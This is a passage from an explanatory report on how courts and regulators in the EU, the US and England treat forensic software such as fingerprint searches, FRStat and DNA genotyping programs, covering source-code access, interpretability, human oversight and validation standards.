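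Protective orders still leave a company at some risk, because it cannot get a secret back after a leak and the few experts qualified to review such code may have worked for its competitors. But the conditions can be so strict that they make the review useless. Adams objected that under Cybergenetics' terms he could not run the code, copy relevant lines or consult a statistician by email. A court that wants a useful review has to let the expert do all three under supervision, or appoint an independent expert who can.

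### Must people be able to understand the model?

Access to code helps little if nobody can follow how the model reaches its result. Swofford and Champod (2022), in *Probabilistic reporting and algorithms in forensic science*, point out that programs based on machine learning are often opaque even to their developers, whether or not the code is public. A neural network's code may be short and clear, but its behaviour depends on millions of numbers learned from examples.

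Brandon Garrett, a law professor, and Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argue in *Interpretable algorithmic forensics* (2023) that criminal courts should not have to accept opaque, or "black box", models. They want "glass box" models, whose reasoning people can inspect, and would make the government justify any use of a black box. They consider the usual excuse, that opaque models are more accurate, mostly a myth. Mistakes such as wrongly entered data are also easier to find in an interpretable model.

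How much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model probably depends on the material. Garrett and Rudin's case for such models is strongest for data that consist of a short list of meaningful facts, and may be weaker for images. In NIST's tests of fingerprint searches, a leading program was far more accurate when given the image than when given only the features that examiners had marked. That program was not designed to be interpretable, so the gap does not prove that a good interpretable model would do badly. It does show that an image can contain a lot of useful information that examiners' usual markings leave out.

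Using an opaque program to search a database is also easier to justify than using one to reach the conclusion. An examiner can check a candidate the program suggests without understanding why the program ranked it first. If the program's score is itself the evidence, the defence has nothing equivalent to check, and Garrett and Rudin's demand becomes much more persuasive.

An interpretable model can still have a bug. The formula in the DNA example with genotypes cc, ac and bc is simple enough to work through by hand, but a program could apply it to the wrong markers without anyone noticing. Someone still has to check that the code implements the model correctly, and to measure separately how often the model errs on real samples.

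### Do courts worry less when software only supports an opinion?

Swofford and Champod predicted in 2021 that software would face fewer legal challenges if conclusions still rested partly on an examiner's opinion. This is plausible, because a court that distrusts the software can exclude it and still hear the examiner.

In late 2021, Swofford and Champod interviewed fifteen people in the justice system: three laboratory managers, three prosecutors, three defence lawyers, three judges and three academics. They asked what role algorithms should play in court, whether trusting them requires access to the source code, whether machine-learning methods are acceptable, and whether the contest between prosecution and defence is enough to regulate algorithms.

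The interviews allowed detailed answers but cannot test the prediction. Swofford and Champod chose people who were already active in forensic policy, and accept that their method does not support broad generalisations. Three of the six judges they invited took part, as did all three defence lawyers they approached. Swofford, who had led the work on FRStat, conducted the interviews himself and sometimes raised one participant's views with the next. Judges may also rule differently on a lawyer's specific objection than their answers to a researcher would suggest.

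Court records provide more direct evidence, but it is mixed. Perlin counts more than 50 admissibility hearings on TrueAllele, which produces the conclusion itself. His company has worked on over a thousand cases, so there has been about one hearing for every 20. FRStat, which only checks examiners' opinions, has come up in testimony far less often, but four courts-martial have ruled on it. The two records are hard to compare because many of the thousand cases will never have reached trial, but they give no sign that supporting software escapes scrutiny once it gets to court.

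New Jersey's courts have also considered software that helps firearms examiners. In *State v. Ghigliotty* (2020), a trial judge ordered prosecutors to produce the algorithms behind BULLETTRAX, a system that makes three-dimensional images of bullets. The appeal court cancelled the order as premature because the defence had not yet shown why it needed the algorithms, though it accepted that defence experts might need them. A year later, the defence in *Pickett* succeeded with a detailed expert declaration. The courts seem to have given more weight to the evidence of need than to whether the software informed an examiner's judgement or replaced it.

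In *Anderson*, Bove noted that his court had accepted fingerprint comparison in 2004, although examiners used a subjective, sliding scale. He reasoned that TrueAllele's analysts had less discretion than those examiners, so their choices were no reason to exclude the result. A court that has accepted a highly subjective method can find it hard to reject a program for being partly subjective.

Courts have admitted fingerprint comparison for generations, but in 2026 the New Jersey Supreme Court ordered a hearing on its reliability, so examiners there may have to defend the method. The order weakens the main legal argument for keeping software in a supporting role. If a court limited what examiners may say about their own comparisons, the Army laboratory could no longer fall back on their opinions. It would need evidence of how reliable its examiners and FRStat are together, which nobody has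 yet measured.

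## Rules that depend on whether software informs or decides

Judges rule on evidence one case at a time, usually long after the laboratory has run its software. Legislators, regulators and standards bodies have tried to set general rules in advance. Some of these rules depend on what a tool is for, some on whether a person reviews its output, and some on who presents the result in court. The same program can therefore be subject to strict requirements under one rule and none under another.

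### High-risk tools in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places heavy duties on those who develop or use AI systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists many of these systems, including those that police forces, or others acting for them, use to "evaluate the reliability of evidence" in an investigation or prosecution. The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, build and test it with suitable data, document how it works and state how accurate it is. A laboratory that uses the system must follow the developer's instructions and assign trained people to oversee it.

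Forensic software falls under this entry only if it counts as AI. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules people have written. An AFIS that uses a neural network clearly qualifies. FRStat is a doubtful case because it applies a fixed formula to an examiner's marks, although its curves come from data. Genotyping programs are doubtful too. Many of them use Bayesian estimation, which the European Commission's 2021 draft listed as an AI technique, but the final Act dropped the list.

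The word "reliability" is also ambiguous. A narrow reading covers only tools that assess whether evidence is trustworthy, such as detectors of forged video. It would exclude genotyping programs, which measure how strongly DNA findings support one proposition over another. A broad reading would include them and fits the Act's purpose better, because a wrong likelihood ratio can harm a suspect as much as an undetected forgery.

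In many European countries a judge appoints the forensic expert, who then isn't working for the police. Those cases may fall under a separate entry, which covers systems that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law.

Database searches could fall under another entry, for remote biometric identification. The Act defines this as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. It lists fingerprint data as an example of biometric data, and a person who left a print at a crime scene takes no active part in the search. But the drafters mainly had cameras and faces in mind, and it is unclear whether identifying someone from a latent print counts as "at a distance".

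If an AFIS search counts as remote biometric identification, a tool at level 0 on Swofford and Champod's scale would fall into one of the Act's most tightly regulated categories. Article 14 would require two competent people to verify an identification separately before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for police work on the grounds that it is disproportionate.

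### The exemption for software that runs second

Even a tool on the high-risk list can escape the duties. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, including because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The exemption applies if the system does any one of four things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete.
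- It detects departures from earlier patterns of decision-making, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment that a person will make.

A system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates personal characteristics such as behaviour or health, can never use the exemption.

The US Army laboratory's use of FRStat seems to fit the second condition, because two examiners finish their comparison before anyone runs the program. If a European laboratory showed examiners the score before they formed an opinion, the activity would not be complete and the condition would not be met. For a scoring program, the EU's line therefore falls between levels 2 and 3 of Swofford and Champod's scale, and depends on whether examiners form an opinion before they see the score.

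There is a good argument against the exemption even at level 2. The Army laboratory does not report the examiners' opinion as an association if the ratio is below 10, and it includes FRStat's figures in its report. Both practices could materially influence what happens to a suspect. Under Article 6(3), the exemption "shall apply" where any of the four conditions holds, which suggests that meeting one is enough. But the opening words base the exemption on the absence of significant risk. A court could hold that a check that can block a reported association does more than improve a completed activity.

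DFIQI, the Army laboratory's program for rating latent prints, fits the third condition better. It predicts what examiners usually decide about a print, so it can flag an unusual decision for review.

One could argue that an AFIS prepares for an assessment, since an examiner still compares the candidates. But the Act's own examples of preparatory work, such as indexing files and translating documents, are much less consequential. An AFIS selects which few people, out of millions, an examiner will consider as the source of a print. The search alone connected Mayfield to the bombing, so it is hard to argue that it had no material influence in his case.

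The developer makes the first decision about whether a system is exempt and has to document the reasons. This decision depends on the purpose the developer intends, which may differ from how a laboratory uses the system. If a laboratory gives an exempt checking program a new purpose that makes it high-risk, Article 25 treats the laboratory as the provider, with the developer's duties. A laboratory that moved a program from level 2 to level 3 might not realise it had taken on those duties, since the software would be unchanged.

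### What Article 14 asks of the person in charge

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name, and to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation.

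This power to override conflicts with Morrison's argument that an examiner's changes make the program's measured error rate inapplicable. A laboratory can partly satisfy both by letting the overseer withdraw a result but not replace it. An analyst who distrusts a genotyping run would then report the mixture as inconclusive, and no untested figure would reach the court. Article 14 also mentions reversing an output, but it requires only that the overseer be able to do so, and the laboratory's procedures can still set out when reversal is justified.

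Oversight is harder to achieve than the list suggests. An analyst with a faint four-person mixture may have the authority to reject the program's likelihood ratio but no independent interpretation of the mixture to justify doing so. Article 14 requires the developer to supply tools and information for oversight, such as diagnostics, but these cannot replace an independent interpretation.

### When the EU duties begin

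None of these high-risk duties applied in late 2026. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act first. National Law Review reports that the amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and postponed the duties for Annex III systems, including those for law enforcement, to 2 December 2027.

A system already on the market when the duties begin has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the amendment clarified which systems benefit from this rule. The original Act set a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. Until then, a laboratory could keep using an old genotyping program without meeting the new duties. This gives developers a reason to avoid major changes, including some that would correct a weakness in the model.

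### SCHUFA and scores that amount to decisions

Another EU law already limits how far police can rely on software. Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive (2016), which governs how police and prosecutors handle personal data, requires member states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. National or EU law can authorise such decisions but must provide safeguards, including a right to human intervention. Decisions based on genetic data, or on biometric data that identify a person, require further safeguards.

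Most forensic software appears to avoid this ban, because a police officer, prosecutor or judge makes the decision that affects the suspect. A ruling on consumer credit casts doubt on that reasoning. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored a woman on how likely she was to repay a loan, and a lender turned her down. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency gave her only general information, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

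In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general privacy law, when a third party "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led the lender to refuse a consumer loan. The EU judges were concerned that counting only the lender's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would not have to explain its calculation and the lender usually could not.

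That reasoning fits DNA evidence well in one respect, because a developer may hold the details of the calculation while the prosecutor relies on the result, so the suspect faces the same gap. Article 11's wording is also close to Article 22's, so the court could plausibly interpret "decision" broadly in both.

Other features of forensic work weaken the analogy. SCHUFA's software produced its score without an analyst, whereas a DNA analyst chooses the number of contributors and decides whether to accept the run. If those choices involve real judgement, the processing is not solely automated. The argument for calling it solely automated is much stronger if the analyst accepts every run with standard settings.

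The number's influence on the final decision is also harder to establish. If prosecutors bring charges in 95 of 100 cases in which the likelihood ratio exceeds a million, they may be relying heavily on the ratio, or those suspects may also have been caught on camera near the scene. Cases in which the other evidence is weak or points away from the suspect would better show how much the ratio matters. A court has to weigh all the evidence before convicting anyone, whereas a lender can adopt a fixed cut-off, so *SCHUFA* probably has more bearing on arrests and charges than on verdicts.

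The right to an explanation carries over least well to law enforcement. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, but the Law Enforcement Directive does not include this in the information a person may demand. Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap with a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision that seriously affects someone. A suspect does not have this right if Article 6(3) exempts the system from being classed as high-risk.

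FRStat is easier to classify under Article 11. Its veto can only block an association, which helps the suspect. The ban covers only decisions that harm someone or significantly affect them, so the veto is unlikely to breach it.

### A human check on cross-border matches

The Prüm II regulation, also from 2024, lets police in one EU country search other countries' databases of DNA profiles, fingerprints and faces. Software looks for matches, but a qualified member of staff in the searching country must manually review and confirm a match before the country that holds the record releases the person's name and other core details. The country holding the record then normally has 48 hours to send them.

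This rule treats the search result as a lead, like an unconfirmed link from a ballistic database. It also puts the human check before the police learn whose record it is. This is useful because a reviewer who does not yet know about a candidate's burglary conviction can't be influenced by it.

How much the check achieves depends on the evidence. A fingerprint examiner may find a difference that the program missed. For a partial DNA profile, the reviewer may find nothing wrong even when the match is a coincidence. Suppose that 1 person in 10 million has the partial profile, and the search covers 20 million people who did not leave the sample:

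expected chance matches = 20,000,000 × (1 / 10,000,000) = 2

In both matches, the recorded markers would really agree. A person checking the comparisons would find no error, because only testing more markers would distinguish the two people from the source.

A requirement for human confirmation would not have prevented the Mayfield error, since several examiners confirmed that match. Such a rule requires a person to check the result but does not specify whether that person should see the software's score or a colleague's conclusion first.

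### Proposed Rule 707 in the United States

US federal law has no general counterpart to the EU's high-risk list. Its main test is Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which governs expert witnesses and incorporates the *Daubert* approach. The party calling the expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on enough data, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case.

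The rule clearly covers an expert who uses software to reach a conclusion. It is less clear what happens when nobody with relevant expertise testifies. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts amendments for the federal courts, gives face recognition as an example. A witness may have "pressed the button" without knowing how the system works. A party might also submit the output with a certificate establishing which machine produced it, but not whether it is right.

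The committee proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* describes the version released for public comment in August 2025. The committee had voted eight to one to publish it. The draft required machine-generated evidence to meet the four requirements of Rule 702 if a party offered it without an expert and the same statement from a human witness would have been expert testimony. It exempted the output of simple scientific instruments.

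The proposal received more than 70 written comments and was discussed at two hearings, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). Some commenters thought there was no problem to solve yet, but the ACLU and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already offering AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Many objected to the term "machine-generated". Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argued that it would cover technology that is not AI. The defence lawyers' association NACDL (2026) welcomed the effort but had concerns about the draft.

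The most serious objection was that setting out how to admit a machine's conclusion without an expert might encourage parties not to call one. The Washington Legal Foundation expected more unreliable evidence as a result. Andrea Roth, who wrote *Machine Testimony*, answered that "the status quo already allows this", as quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She is right that a party can already try, so the rule would add a hurdle where none clearly exists, but it could also make the practice look more respectable.

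In May 2026 the committee revised the draft to meet several of these objections. The new version refers to artificial intelligence, requires advance notice to the other side and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. A judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests, only in "exceptional circumstances".

The accompanying note lists what a judge would usually consider, including whether validation covered circumstances similar enough to those of the case and whether anyone independent of the developer had evaluated the system. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should in most cases find that its reliability has not been shown. But an expert could still establish reliability by describing how the system was trained and using validation studies to show a low error rate. The note's position thus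 falls between Garrett and Rudin's demand for interpretable models and the view that good test results are enough.

Once a judge had admitted the evidence, a party could present it to the jury without an expert. The committee recognises that the other side would then have nobody to cross-examine, and suggests that the judge warn jurors not to assume a result is reliable just because a machine produced it.

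Draft Rule 707 would change little for most forensic laboratories, because an examiner normally testifies and Rule 702 applies. A DNA analyst who knows a lot about DNA but little about the program is the difficult case. The draft is aimed at witnesses without expertise, such as a technician who types in a question and prints out the answer. An analyst who qualifies as an expert would probably keep the evidence outside Rule 707, even if the analyst could not defend the program's model of peak heights. A judge could still demand better proof under Rule 702, as judges can now.

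Rule 707 is not in force, and may never be. On 7 May 2026, the committee decided not to publish the revised version for comment until technology experts had discussed it at the committee's autumn meeting. That month, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a symposium in October was to consider whether the rule was needed. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project.

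### England and Wales: a presumption and a code

Courts in England and Wales, by contrast, presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it may not have been. If the defence produces such evidence, the prosecution has to prove that the computer was working.

Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, the prosecution first had to show that a computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the accuracy of the document it produced, before using that document as evidence of a fact. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing section 69 in 1997, and the presumption that computers work properly replaced it in 2000.

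The danger became obvious in the Post Office scandal, in which courts relied on false evidence from the Horizon accounting system to convict hundreds of people who ran local post offices. The Ministry of Justice asked for views on reform in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (January 2025). The paper distinguishes evidence that software generates, which a reform would cover, from evidence that a device merely records, such as photographs and text messages. Generated evidence includes the output of algorithms and AI, so a likelihood ratio from a genotyping program should qualify, although the paper does not list forensic comparison programs among its examples.

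The proposed boundary is questionable in places. The ministry would leave out breathalyser readings, but a breath-alcohol device calculates its reading rather than simply recording it. The independent review in New Jersey found significant errors in the code of one such device.

A presumption about whether a computer was working also does not cover much of what can go wrong with forensic software. STRmix and TrueAllele may both have been running as designed when they gave very different ratios in the California drug case. New York City's FST program was running as programmed when it silently dropped markers. Repealing the presumption would make prosecutors prove that a program ran properly, but they would also need to show that its model suited the sample. The call for evidence closed in April 2025, and the government does not appear to have published a response.

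The Forensic Science Regulator's code deals more directly with the quality of the method. The regulator is a public official with legal powers under a 2021 Act, and the code has had statutory force since October 2023. The code requires laboratories to validate a method for its intended use before applying it to casework, show that their staff are competent, and disclose in their reports whether they comply with the code. Laboratories also need accreditation from an outside body for many activities.

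These duties apply to the whole method, whether a person or a program does most of the work. A laboratory that used FRStat under the code would have to validate the comparison, the marking of features and the program together, in the way the laboratory used them. This suits methods that combine human judgement and software better than a rule that depends on first establishing whether the software or the examiner decides.

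A court can take a breach of the code into account, but a breach does not automatically make evidence inadmissible. The regulator can investigate and order a laboratory to stop an activity that puts the course of justice at risk. In a dispute about DNA software, the code may help a defendant more than reforming the presumption would, because it gives the defence a list of validation records to ask for.

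### ISO 21043 and the DNA validation standards

ISO 21043 is an international standard for forensic work, from the crime scene to the report. ISO published the parts on analysis, interpretation and reporting in 2025. The standard is voluntary unless a law, regulator or accreditation body requires it.

The standard's part on interpretation separates investigative opinions, which suggest explanations or lines of inquiry, from evaluative opinions, which assess findings under competing propositions. An evaluative opinion follows the logic of the likelihood ratio, but the probabilities can come from a statistical model or an examiner's judgement. The standard therefore divides forensic work by the question the opinion answers. A fingerprint examiner at level 0 and a laboratory that reports a program's likelihood ratio at level 4 both give evaluative opinions if they address the same two propositions.

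The standards for DNA software are much more specific. In the United States, the main ones are 2015 guidelines from SWGDAM, an FBI-supported working group of DNA scientists, and a 2020 standard, ANSI/ASB 018, for validating probabilistic genotyping systems. Both divide validation into two stages. The developer, or a laboratory working on its behalf, first shows that the method works in general. Each laboratory then tests the program with its own equipment, settings and types of sample.

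The tests in the SWGDAM guidelines cover the weaknesses that courts have argued about. Laboratories check how the likelihood ratio behaves for true contributors as the amount of DNA falls, how often non-contributors get a ratio above 1, and how much the ratio varies between repeated runs. They also deliberately enter the wrong number of contributors to see how much the result changes.

The FBI's quality standards, which bind laboratories that use the national DNA database, also require a new validation after a major software revision and at least a test that the program still works after a minor one. The laboratory has to decide whether a revision is major or minor. A change that raises a likelihood ratio by ten orders of magnitude is clearly major, whether the company calls it a correction or a modelling decision.

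Standards of this kind would have supported the New York judge who excluded the STRmix result in the Hillary case because the state laboratory had not done its own validation of the program. They help less when an analyst reruns only surprising results, because a laboratory can pass every test of the software while its analysts reject some casework runs for reasons the validation did not cover.

### The same three tools under each rule

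The next table applies these rules to an AFIS search for a latent print, FRStat as a required check after two examiners agree, and a genotyping program whose ratio goes into the report. It assumes that a laboratory in each jurisdiction uses these tools this way.

| Rule | AFIS search | FRStat | Genotyping program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swofford and Champod's scale | Level 0 | Level 2 | Level 4 |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Possibly high-risk as biometric identification | Probably exempt, if it is AI | Probably high-risk, if it is AI |
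| EU ban on solely automated decisions | Unlikely to apply if an examiner compares the candidates | Unlikely to apply | Arguable after *SCHUFA* |
| Prüm II | A person must confirm a cross-border match | Not covered | Not covered |
| Draft US Rule 707 | Only if no expert testifies | Only if no expert testifies | Only if no expert testifies |
| English presumption that computers work | Applies | Applies | Applies |
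| ISO 21043 | Investigative | Evaluative | Evaluative |
| US standards for DNA software | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

The frameworks disagree most about AFIS searches. Swofford and Champod put them at the bottom of their scale because the examiner still evaluates the prints. The AI Act may put them near the top because a search can pick one person out of millions, and Prüm II requires a human check for the same reason. These rules address different harms. Swofford and Champod's scale covers what supports a conclusion in court, but a person wrongly singled out by a search can be detained without ever reaching trial, as Mayfield was for two weeks.

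For FRStat, only the EU rules depend on whether examiners form an opinion before they see the score. If a laboratory let examiners see the score first, the program would move to level 3 and probably lose its exemption, but the English presumption, draft Rule 707 and ISO 21043 would apply as before. A European laboratory that wanted to rely on the exemption would need to record when each examiner reached an opinion and when someone ran the program. This record would also protect the independence of the examiner's opinion.

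Genotyping programs receive the most scrutiny overall, through the DNA standards and probably the AI Act. Draft Rule 707 is the exception, because whether it applies depends on the witness. If a laboratory sends an analyst who can explain the peaks but not the program, the rule's extra protections would probably not apply, even though the defendant needs them almost as much as one who faces the program's output without a witness.
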